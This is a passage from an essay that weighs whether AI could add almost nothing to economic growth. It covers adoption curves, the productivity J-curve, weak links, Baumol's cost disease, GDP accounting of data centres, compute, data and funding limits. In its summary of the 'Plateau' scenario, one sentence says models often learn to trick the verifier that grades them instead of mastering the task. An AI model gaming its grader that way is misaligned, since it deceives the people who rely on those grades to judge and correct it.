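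### Forecasts that already assume a halt

Acemoglu's calculation assumes that AI's abilities stay as they were in the studies he used and that only adoption changes. Cunningham's list of the assumptions behind 12 forecasts shows that many other economists have in effect done the same. Goldman Sachs fixed the difficulty of the tasks that AI can do. The International Monetary Fund's forecast for Europe used Acemoglu's method with almost the same numbers, and the OECD assumed a constant cost saving of 30%. Such totals are closer to estimates of what AI would do if progress stopped, though readers usually take them as predictions of what it will do.

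Forecasts of what today's models would add to growth if they never improved range from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to about 1.5. Korinek and Suh's forecast of 18% growth a year and Epoch AI's of 30% both assume that AI keeps taking over harder tasks. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is therefore about whether the models will improve.

Some forecasts fit neither group. Aghion and Bunel estimated a gain of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year by comparing AI with the spread of computers and electricity, but both technologies improved as they spread. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek forecast an 18% rise in productivity over ten years. That would not require better models if today's could make every office worker 30% more productive. They also added a percentage point of lasting extra growth from faster innovation, which models that never improved could hardly sustain.

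The agreement among the low forecasts is also weaker evidence than it seems. The forecast for Europe and another by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, both reuse the 23% from the computer vision study. If that number is too low, so are all the forecasts that use it. The high forecasts have the same weakness, since the Bank for International Settlements took its assumption of 1.5 points a year partly from Goldman Sachs.

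### Electricity and computers

It is hard to tell from these totals when the gains would arrive. Electricity is the standard example of a long delay. Power stations began supplying customers in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, as the economic historian Paul David recounted in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

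At first, factory owners replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine, which saved some fuel. The large savings came when they gave every machine its own motor, because they could then place machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Many owners waited to make this change until their old factory had worn out.

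Computers followed a similar course. Businesses began buying them in the 1950s, yet in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s and slowed again about ten years later.

Electric motors are a better guide than computers to what would happen if AI stopped improving. Computers became thousands of times more powerful for their price as they spread, so the effect of adoption cannot be separated from the effect of better machines. Motors improved too, but much of their benefit came from redesigning factories around existing motors.

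Briggs and Kodnani concluded from such cases that a productivity boom starts about twenty years after the breakthrough, when around half of businesses have adopted the technology. That would be the early 2040s, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022. AI is probably spreading faster, because firms can use it on computers they already own. In January 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude use per person could even out across American states in two to five years, which The Decoder reports is about ten times as fast as important technologies spread in the twentieth century. But use could even out while remaining light, and Anthropic's estimate doesn't show that firms are reorganising their work any faster than factory owners did.

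### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising work costs money before it raises output. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes how this distorts productivity statistics. Statisticians count a firm's purchase of a machine as investment, which is part of GDP. They miss most of the investment a firm makes when its staff spend months learning new software, tidying records and redesigning procedures. The firm seems to produce less with the same staff, so measured productivity falls below its true level. Later the new procedures raise output without much further effort, and measured productivity grows faster than true productivity, so its path on a graph looks like a J.

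Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure, after counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software.

If AI follows the same path, its measured contribution could be zero or negative for several years while firms prepare to use it. But a technology that wasted time would look the same at first, so the J-curve can explain poor early statistics without showing that they will improve. Direct measurements of time saved, such as the coding experiments, are better evidence of whether they will.

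A halt in AI progress might even bring the recovery forward. While models improve every few months, a firm that redesigns its work around one may soon have to do it again, so some firms may prefer to wait. If the models stopped changing, firms could redesign their work once. This effect is speculative, but it would partly offset the loss from having no better models.

### How widely people use AI now

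In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited by Korinek and colleagues. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32%, because large firms are more likely to use it. By December 2026, about a quarter of firms used AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau survey results reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

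Surveys of workers give higher numbers, but most of the use is occasional. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

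AI's effect on output depends on the share of suitable work that people actually do with it. This is much lower than the share of firms that use AI, because a firm counts as a user even if only one department uses it for a few tasks. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that in mid-2026 people used AI for only 10% of the work it was suited to. With their other inputs, this implies that AI had raised TFP by about 0.25% by then and that most of the gain available from existing models is still to come.

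### How the gain fades

Wider use of today's models can add to growth. Suppose that full use of them would raise output by 4%, and that the share of suitable work done with AI rises from 25% to 75% in eight years. That 50-point rise would raise output by half of 4%, or 2%, which is about 0.25 percentage points of extra growth a year.

The contribution then has to shrink, because at most a quarter of the work is left to shift to AI. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. On the standard version of this curve, the ratio of work done with AI to work done without it grows by the same factor in every period. Here the ratio rises ninefold in eight years, from 1:3 to 3:1, so after another eight years it is 27:1.

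| Years from now | Share of suitable work done with AI | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 25% to 75% | 0.25 points |
| 8–16 | 75% to 96% | 0.11 points |
| 16–24 | 96% to nearly 100% | 0.02 points |

Output ends up 3% higher than if use had stayed at 25%. If full use raised output by 8%, the top of Anthropic's revised range, every figure in the last column would double. Starting from 10% instead of 25% would leave more of the gain to come, but firms would probably need longer to reach 75%.

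The J-curve could hide the early gains. Suppose that for the first four years firms retrain staff and redesign procedures, using work worth 0.5% of output that GDP doesn't count. In the first year, measured growth would be 0.25 points lower than without AI, because the uncounted 0.5 is larger than the gain of 0.25. It would be 0.25 points higher in each of the next three years, and 0.75 points higher in the fifth, when staff return to their normal work.

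In this example, a halt at the end of 2026 would bring AI's contribution close to zero in the 2040s. The Penn Wharton Budget Model forecasts a slower decline. It projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, just under 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075, which adds roughly 0.15 points a year to growth at first, then 0.07, then 0.04. That forecast allows the saving on each task to rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, so it includes some improvement in the tools. With fixed models, the later gains would be smaller.

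## How useful AI could leave measured growth near zero

AI's contribution to growth could also stay close to zero even if the models improve every year. The best-developed argument for this is about bottleneck tasks, which the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones calls *weak links*.

### Weak links

The idea goes back to a 1993 model that the economist Michael Kremer named after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Better engines would not have saved the shuttle. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post on Jones's work, applies the same reasoning to AI and growth.

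Suppose that one unit of output takes one hour of work. Let s be the share of that hour spent on tasks that AI speeds up, and let x be the speed-up. Those tasks now take s/x of an hour and the others still take 1 − s, so an hour of work produces

Y = 1/(s/x + 1 − s)

However large x becomes, Y cannot exceed 1/(1 − s). Spending on software makes up about 2% of the US economy, whereas the 1% used earlier covered only the cost of employing programmers. If AI made software free and unlimited, output would be multiplied by 1/0.98, a rise of about 2%. Balsinde (2026) reports the same figure in a summary of a seminar on work by Jones and Christopher Tonetti. If the gain arrived over ten years, it would add 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, and nothing after that.

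| Share of tasks AI speeds up | Gain if twice as fast | Gain if ten times as fast | Gain if infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1.8% | 2% |
| 20% | 11% | 22% | 25% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 90% | 82% | 426% | 900% |

Doubling the speed of a fifth of all tasks raises output five times as much as making software free.

The formula assumes that the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions and that people move freely from the tasks AI takes over to those that remain. These assumptions make little difference when s is small. Free software would add 4% with the elasticity of 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use, and 0.5% if the elasticity were 0.2 and nobody could change tasks. The assumptions matter much more when s is large. Conversable Economist describes an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, and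 GDP rises by only 19%. The formula gives 100% for the same case. An elasticity of 0.2 with nobody changing tasks gives 19%, and an elasticity of 0.5 with free movement gives 300%. The weak-links argument is therefore strong for AI that does a few tasks very well, but much weaker for AI that can do most office work.

The history of computers suggests that the elasticity is low. Jones and Tonetti note in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper. Instead, the share of US business income going to information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, though a falling share fits any value below 1.

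They also estimated that 87% of the growth in US total factor productivity from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving, but only at the tasks they already did in 1950. The exact figure is uncertain because they relied on ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated and when. But the result suggests how AI could most plausibly keep improving and still add almost nothing to growth. Each new model would do the same work better than the last but take over few other tasks.

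### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described a related problem in terms of prices. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago. But the players' pay has to keep up with wages in industries where output per worker has soared, or they would find other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. In general, whatever is hard to improve takes up a growing share of spending, a pattern known as Baumol's cost disease.

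The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) notes that televisions have become cheap while health care and child care have become more expensive. It also compares a barista in Washington, who earns about $17 an hour, with the average wage in India of $2 to $3. The barista's own productivity explains little of that difference; coffee shops in Washington pay more because they have to compete for staff with more productive employers.

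The effect on growth can be severe. Suppose an economy spends half its income on goods and half on services, and people always want the same quantity of goods for each unit of services. AI raises productivity in making goods by 10% a year but cannot improve services. Growth then equals the goods' share of spending times 10%.

| Year | Goods' share of spending | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
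| 10 | 28% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 13% | 1.3% |
| 30 | 5% | 0.5% |

AI improves just as fast in year 30 as at the start, but its contribution has fallen by nine tenths.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, relied partly on this argument in 2025 when he guessed, without using a model, that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to US growth. Health care, education and government are slow to change, and he expects them to make up more of the economy as other work becomes cheaper. His figure is several times Acemoglu's estimate and far from zero, since an extra half a point a year for 40 years would leave output about 22% larger than it would otherwise be.

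### New inventions and steady growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) pointed out that electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived in that time without raising the rate for long. One explanation is that new ideas keep getting harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation essay quotes an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that the productivity of American research halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. If AI doubled research effort once, growth would stay at its usual rate for another 13 years.

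AI may therefore be the latest in a series of inventions that each kept growth near 2%, in which case the growth rate would not change. Its contribution, g − g₀, would still be positive, because growth without AI, g₀, would have fallen below 2%. Jones called continued growth of 2% the worst case and said he found it more persuasive that AI would change the economy profoundly over the next 25 years.

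### Data centres in the GDP accounts

Building data centres adds to GDP before anyone uses them, but estimates of how much differ more than tenfold. The investment firm Apollo credits AI investment with about 1.3 percentage points of US growth over three quarters, or 65% of the total (*The Daily Spark*, 2026). Goldman Sachs puts the boost at about 0.1 points, according to a Taiwanese news report on the bank's research (方, 2026, *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩*).

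Imports explain part of the difference. Statisticians calculate GDP as

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

When an American company buys a $100,000 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100,000. Imports are subtracted from GDP because they were not made in America, so US GDP does not change. Apollo does not subtract imports in its estimate and says the true boost is probably somewhat smaller. Goldman's estimate is low mainly because most of the roughly $600 billion that American companies spend on AI each year goes to imported chips and servers.

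Only the increase in spending counts towards growth. Suppose GDP is $30 trillion and AI investment rises from $400 billion to $600 billion. The extra $200 billion is 0.7% of GDP. If $170 billion of it pays for imports, the remaining $30 billion adds 0.1 percentage points to growth.

Imports are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two estimates. To bring 1.3 points down to 0.1, imports would have to make up more than 90% of what Apollo counted. But software is one of the largest items in Apollo's total, and American firms write much of it themselves. The national accounts also have no separate line for AI, so a total for software and computers probably includes some that firms would have bought without AI.

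Neither estimate measures AI's contribution as defined at the start, because without AI some of the builders, electricity and money would have gone into other projects. Imported chips count towards the GDP of the places that make them, and therefore towards world GDP, so a low American figure does not mean that the value has disappeared.

AI companies' revenue can be misleading in a similar way. If a law firm spends $1,000 on AI and sells the same services as before at the same price, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises by $1,000 and the law firm's falls by $1,000. GDP rises only when the lawyers use the time they save to produce something else. AI revenue could therefore grow very quickly for a while without any growth in output.

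### Could weak demand shrink the economy?

Imas uses a parable to drop economists' usual assumption that people will buy whatever the economy can produce. The parable is set on an island where 100 workers and 10 owners of capital live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over the fishing, so the workers harvest coconuts instead. Then machines take over the harvesting too, and the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items when it could produce 10,000.

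In his model, output equals what people spend. Let b be the amount they would buy whatever their current income, and m the share that they spend of each extra dollar of income, averaged over workers and owners. Output is then

Y = b/(1 − m)

In the earlier example, labour's share starts at 60%, so m is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62. With b at 38, output is 100. When labour's share falls to 5%, m falls to 0.235. Cheaper goods raise b only to 40, so output drops to 52.

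The same formula gives the labour share below which output starts to fall.

| Rise in b as goods become cheaper | Output falls if labour's share drops below |
|---|---|
| 5%, as in Imas's example | 57% |
| 43%, in line with a 30% fall in prices | 37% |
| 100% | 6% |
| More than 111% | Never |

The first row shows that Imas's example needs labour's share to fall only from 60% to 57%. Its extreme assumption is that people would buy only 5% more when prices fell by 30%. Imas himself doubts that people run out of things to want, and mentions air conditioning, foreign travel and video games as purchases that earlier generations never imagined.

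If b rose by 43%, output would shrink only if labour's share fell by more than a third. A smaller fall would still reduce the gain. With labour's share at 50%, output would rise by 21% instead of 43%. Weak demand could therefore much more plausibly reduce AI's contribution than make it negative.

The basic model also assumes that nobody invests the money that owners save. When Imas adds investment to the model, investment has to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to keep output at 100 after labour's share collapses. If interest rates can't fall far enough to raise investment that much, output drops to about 37. By comparison, Goldman expects spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to reach nearly 4% of the US economy by the end of 2027, according to C-Level Folha's *IA continua sendo força dominante de investimentos empresariais nos EUA em 2027* (2026). Investment on that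 scale could absorb the savings from a moderate shift of income towards owners, but not from a near-total one.

The Foundation for American Innovation essay argues that shortfalls in demand are temporary because central banks and governments can correct them. Lower interest rates would not be enough in Imas's extreme case, but the government could give people money to spend. He favours a public investment fund that pays dividends to every citizen, as Alaska's does.

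### Robots Are Us

Seth Benzell and colleagues describe a slower route to lower output in their paper *Robots Are Us*, which Imas summarises. In their model, machines and code produce goods, while people provide services that nobody can automate. Everyone works when young and lives on savings when old, and those savings pay for the economy's machines.

When code lasts longer, programmers are at first in demand because their work keeps its value, and wages and savings rise. But old code then piles up and competes with new code, so firms need fewer programmers. Many of them move into services, which pushes down wages there too. Young people earn and save less, so the capital stock shrinks. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it started. Wages drop by 25% and the capital stock by 65%.

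This outcome depends on low saving. Young people in that simulation have a saving rate of 0.2, and with a rate of 0.85 people end up permanently better off. Each period in the model also lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives governments or pension funds time to build up capital. Even if the whole drop from the peak happened within one period, it would lower growth by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year, so an economy that would otherwise grow by 2% would still grow. The model thus shows how AI could reduce growth for decades, but it doesn't convincingly show how total growth could fall to zero.

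### Productivity statistics so far

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes from national figures that AI's effect on productivity growth appears to be small so far. American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but the paper attributes most of the improvement to causes that predate generative AI. The researchers completed most of their analysis in June 2026.

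Korinek and colleagues' inputs imply a gain of 0.25%, which is only 0.07 percentage points a year when spread over the three and a half years from ChatGPT's release to mid-2026. That would be hard to detect in the statistics. Total factor productivity in American business has grown by an average of 1.2% a year since 1950, and its growth varies by far more than 0.07 points from one year to the next. The Federal Reserve paper is good evidence against a large effect so far, such as a full point a year, but it cannot distinguish a small effect from none.

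Carollo and colleagues also found that data centres have driven up the prices of memory chips and other parts, which, together with more expensive software, has raised overall inflation. A phone maker that pays more for memory may produce less, so part of AI's early contribution could be offset by lower output in other industries. The researchers still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity.

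Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* reports that AI has brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology. But profits are a poor measure of output. If every insurer uses AI to process claims more cheaply, competition may force them all to lower their prices. Profits would then stay the same, while customers paid less for the same insurance and real output rose.

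### Why the share of tasks may not stay small

In the weak-links formula, AI's contribution to growth can stay near zero only if s, the share of tasks AI makes free, stays small. If s rose from 2% to 20% over twenty years, output would rise by about 22%, or one percentage point a year. Later increases would have larger effects. Raising s from 50% to 60% would raise the limit on output by a quarter, and raising it from 90% to 95% would double it.

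Jones and Tonetti's historical result supports both this reply and the argument for zero. If most productivity growth since 1950 came from giving machines new tasks, an AI system that can learn many kinds of work could matter more than past machines. Their own forecasts don't include zero. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, once the last weak links are gone. The forecasts differ widely because Jones and Tonetti don't know how fast firms will automate the remaining tasks.

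Their critics disagree with them on the same question. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to come sooner. Recent progress in coding and mathematics does not settle the question, because much of the remaining work is physical or requires someone who is trusted or legally responsible.

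### Benefits that GDP misses

AI may also improve in ways that the statistics do not capture. If next year's chatbot is twice as useful but still costs $20 a month, measured real output rises only if statisticians adjust the price for quality. A group of economists, including researchers from Anthropic and the Bank of Canada, estimates that the American AI economy is growing by about 2,000% a year. They call this growth "largely invisible in conventional GDP statistics", according to Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult*.

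When businesses use the better tool, its unmeasured quality can still show up in what they produce. Most of what GDP misses altogether is the benefit to people at home, such as free medical advice or help with schoolwork. GDP also misses the value of longer lives. Jones compared France with the United States, where GDP per person is about 50% higher. Once he counted France's longer lives, greater leisure and lower inequality, most of the gap disappeared. If AI found cures for common diseases, people might value them more than any rise in income.

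This is a good reason not to judge AI by GDP alone, because AI could greatly improve people's lives while adding nothing to measured growth. But it does not refute the prediction that measured growth will hardly change.

### What growth of 4% to 5% would require

Sceptics of explosive growth can still expect growth well above zero, though they are sometimes thought to predict almost none. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. It would require, among other things, fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on whatever AI automates, and enough buyers for the output. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. But they consider 4% to 5% a year a much more reasonable baseline, even though Imas had worked out how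 AI could shrink the economy.

They stress that this is not a forecast, and they recommend considering the level of output before its growth rate. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles output in 15 years, whereas growth of 2% raises it by 35%. AI would therefore have to make output about 49% larger than it would be without AI. In the weak-links formula, that requires making a third of all tasks free, or doing 41% of them five times as fast. If the productivity gain also led to more investment, as in Korinek and colleagues' baseline, making about a fifth of tasks free would be enough. Even that is far more than the evidence on today's models supports, so a baseline of 4% to 5% already assumes much more progress and adoption.

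A contribution near zero also requires strong assumptions. Suppose AI adds less than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth for 15 years, or less than about 1.5% in total. If it cuts the cost of each task by 26%, as in Korinek and colleagues' lowest scenario, people could use it for no more than about 6% of the economy's work. People already make significant use of Claude for tasks that account for 14% of the economy's work, although they still do most of that work without it. AI's contribution would stay this small only if people kept doing more than half of that 14% without AI until the 2040s and AI did not spread to other work.

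## Whether progress could stop for technical or financial reasons

A contribution to growth close to zero is much more plausible if the models stop improving. Frontier models improve because companies train them with more computing power, find better algorithms and gather new data, all of which take money and electricity. A shortage of any one of these inputs would slow progress but would be far from enough to stop it.

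| Input | What would slow progress | What it would take for the input to add nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Companies add less of it than the year before | They only replace worn-out chips, and new chips are no better than old ones |
| Algorithms | Ideas get harder to find, or researchers can test fewer of them | Nobody finds a better method for years |
| Data | Developers run out of public text | Models also stop learning from artificial data and from practice |
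| Electricity | Data centres wait years for a grid connection | No new power arrives, and chips stop doing more work per watt |
| Money | Investors want higher returns, so companies delay projects | No company or government anywhere pays for better models |

Money matters most, because it pays for all the others.

### Computing power and electricity

The AI computing capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If it had always grown at that pace, chips added in the last year would provide 60% of installed compute (the total capacity of AI chips in use). The total would then keep growing even if companies cut their purchases deeply.

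| Computing power added next year, compared with this year | Growth in installed compute |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times as much | 150% |
| The same | 60% |
| Half | 30% |
| A tenth | 6% |

These figures don't account for chips wearing out. If chips last five years, those now due for replacement provide only about 1% as much computing power as this year's new ones, so purchases would have to fall by about 99% before total computing power shrank. A recession is very unlikely to cause such a fall, though a war that cut off the supply of chips might.

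But chips are useless without power. Ed Zitron, a technology writer and one of the AI industry's harshest critics, estimates in *Dead Money* (2026) that $200 billion to $300 billion of the chips Nvidia has sold since 2022 are in warehouses or in data centres waiting for electricity. He also quotes a Financial Times report on Morgan Stanley research that found more than half of the AI servers sold between 2026 and 2028 might have nowhere to plug in. Transformers, cooling equipment and skilled workers are scarce too.

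If half of all new chips never ran, the total in use would be half as large but would still grow 2.5-fold a year, which would put the industry about nine months behind. A fixed limit on how much capacity the grid can connect each year would be more serious. The total would then grow by only 60% in the first year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third. Even if no new power became available, companies could replace old chips with newer ones that do more work for the same electricity.

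### The data wall and the "Plateau" scenario

Language models first learn by predicting text, and the supply of good text is limited. In 2022 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that developers could use up the best of it before 2026. They later moved the date for all public human text to between 2026 and 2032. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that the field had reached "peak data".

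This limit, often called the data wall, is the starting point of "Plateau", one of five possible futures that Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe in *Advanced AI*. They wrote the scenario for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, and do not present it as a forecast.

In the scenario, developers run out of good data, and extra computing power brings ever smaller gains. They turn to training by trial and error, in which a program called a verifier grades the model's attempts. This works well in mathematics and coding, but every other field needs its own verifier, and models often learn to trick the verifier instead of mastering the task. Meanwhile, a trade war makes data centres more expensive, and investors lose interest. Progress has largely levelled off by late 2026.

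In early 2027 the leading company makes a last attempt to end the plateau, with five times as much computing power as anyone has used for a public model. The scenario has two endings. In one, the new model is only slightly better, AI shares collapse and many start-ups close, but tens of millions of people keep using AI products, and by 2028 investors are cautiously returning. In the other, the attempt succeeds and the plateau ends within months.

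AI's contribution to growth is not close to zero in either ending. *The future of AI*, the web version from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, concludes that wide adoption of even current AI would change how people work.

### Capability trends up to November 2026

AI models have kept improving so far. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score. The best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to figures collected by the visualisation group Globaia.

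Progress also sped up at about the time when the data wall should have slowed it. Epoch AI estimates that the index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. The first reasoning model scored about 137, so at that rate the best score would have reached about 167 by November 2026. Fable 5.2 was roughly half a year ahead of that pace.

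Scores on individual benchmarks rose even faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI designed to be extremely hard. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% of them. The Decoder later reported scores of about 75% for GPT-5.5 and higher for Claude Fable 5. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

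The data wall may still have been real. Models without reasoning improved less than half as fast as the best ones, and developers kept up the pace by finding another way to train models. Without it, progress might have slowed to around 6 points a year rather than stopped.

The index cannot rule out that the new method will also stop producing gains. A technology close to its limit can improve steadily until shortly before it slows down, and nobody knows whether a third method would be ready in time. The trend also depends on enormous growth in computing power, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if that growth ended.

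Another weakness is that the benchmarks mostly test work with answers that are easy to check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. AI could thus keep improving at mathematics and coding while levelling off at work that no program can grade, and the index might barely show this partial plateau. But Hong's test covers only one organisation at one time, so it shows a gap between benchmarks and real work but not whether the gap is closing.

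### How far better algorithms depend on computing power

If installed compute stopped growing, better algorithms could still improve the models, and time horizons offer one way to estimate by how much. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that better algorithms account for 46% of this growth and more computing power for the rest.

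If only algorithms improved, the doubling time would therefore rise from 131 days to about 285. Tadepalli allows the 46% to vary from 31% to 71%, which gives a doubling time of roughly six to fourteen months. At any of these rates, models would improve a great deal in five years.

But algorithms might also improve more slowly, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Most ideas fail, and researchers usually have to train a model to find out which ones work. If a laboratory hires twice as many researchers without buying more chips, everyone may wait longer for their experiments.

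Nobody knows how much this limits progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025) compared leading AI companies' research staff and computing power over about a decade. Depending on the method, they found that researchers can either readily replace computing power or hardly replace it at all. The pessimistic result assumes that researchers must test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. If small experiments reliably predict how large models behave, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can keep learning for a long time.

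The 46% share for algorithms is probably too high as a guide to how much progress would continue without more chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In small models, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older design grows as models get larger, so a laboratory that could never train larger models would have missed most of that gain.

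Tadepalli's model can be used to estimate how quickly progress would fade if research effort stopped growing. Between them, his sources suggest that the computing power needed for a fixed task falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, or 0.92 in logarithms. Research staff at the leading laboratories has been growing by about 0.86 a year in logarithms, or 2.4-fold. In his model each improvement is harder to find than the last, so if the number of researchers stayed the same and AI did none of the work, the yearly rate of improvement after t years would be

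g(t) = 0.92/(1 + 0.86t)

Efficiency would still be improving by about 29% a year after three years and 10% a year after ten. The slowdown would be gentler if researchers often duplicate one another's work today, since extra staff would then have contributed less to past progress. The formula has no upper limit on what algorithms can achieve, so it can't be used to test whether one exists. It also leaves out the shortage of computing power for experiments.

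### AI that does AI research

AI can now do part of this research, so progress might sustain itself without more chips or people. Tadepalli studied when this would happen. He distinguished capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research AI does with a given amount of computing power.

AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do both have to improve quickly. If AI becomes more efficient but can't do certain tasks, those tasks become bottlenecks for the laboratory. If AI learns to do every task but becomes no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work, and the laboratory gains no extra researchers.

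Progress keeps accelerating if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles both efficiency and the limit that the remaining human tasks place on research. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 doublings for efficiency, barely above the threshold of one, and 3.45 for that limit. When he varied his inputs over their plausible ranges, progress accelerated in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Where it didn't, the reason was usually that efficiency improved too slowly. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of acceleration, because the inputs are so uncertain.

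Those failures matter more than the successes to the question of whether progress could stop. In his model, they slow progress rather than stop it. Any research that AI does also adds to what people would have done, so it makes a stop for lack of ideas less likely.

It offers less protection against a shortage of chips or money. Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers, and leaves out what laboratories need for experiments and training new models. If experiments are the bottleneck, a million AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for results. Running them would also cost money, which a laboratory in financial trouble might prefer to spend on serving paying customers.

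### What companies have promised to spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025. Goldman Sachs projects that AI investment will equal 1.9% of American GDP in 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal, cited in Zitron's *How Has AI Changed The Economy?* (2026). No single new industry has accounted for a larger share since the railways of the late nineteenth century.

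For years these companies paid for data centres mostly from their profits. The largest builders' AI investment now nearly equals the cash their businesses bring in, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis paper covered in EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026). Alphabet and Meta have negative free cash flow, meaning they invest more cash than they take in, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). They have to cover the difference by borrowing, selling shares or using their savings. Both companies can still be profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over many years.

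Borrowing has grown accordingly. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing that year, about five times as much as in all of 2023. These figures come from the US central bank's November report on financial stability, summarised in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The report also found that seven large companies had more than $3 trillion of commitments that do not count as debt. About $1 trillion is for leases that have not started yet. The other $2 trillion consists of guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a customer must pay for a service even if it no longer wants it.

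The $3 trillion is a maximum. The payments will stretch over many years, and a company pays on a guarantee only if something goes wrong. If Meta guarantees the value of a data centre it rents, for example, it owes nothing extra as long as the building keeps that value. The total is therefore a poor estimate of likely losses, but it shows that these companies are much more exposed to a fall in demand for AI than their debts suggest.

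### The case for a funding collapse

Zitron thinks the money will run out. In an interview with him, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment distinguished critics who consider language models a technical dead end from those who say the finances don't work, and placed Zitron among the leaders of the second group. The financial argument does not depend on the technical one, because investors can lose money on a technology that works if they build too much of it too early.

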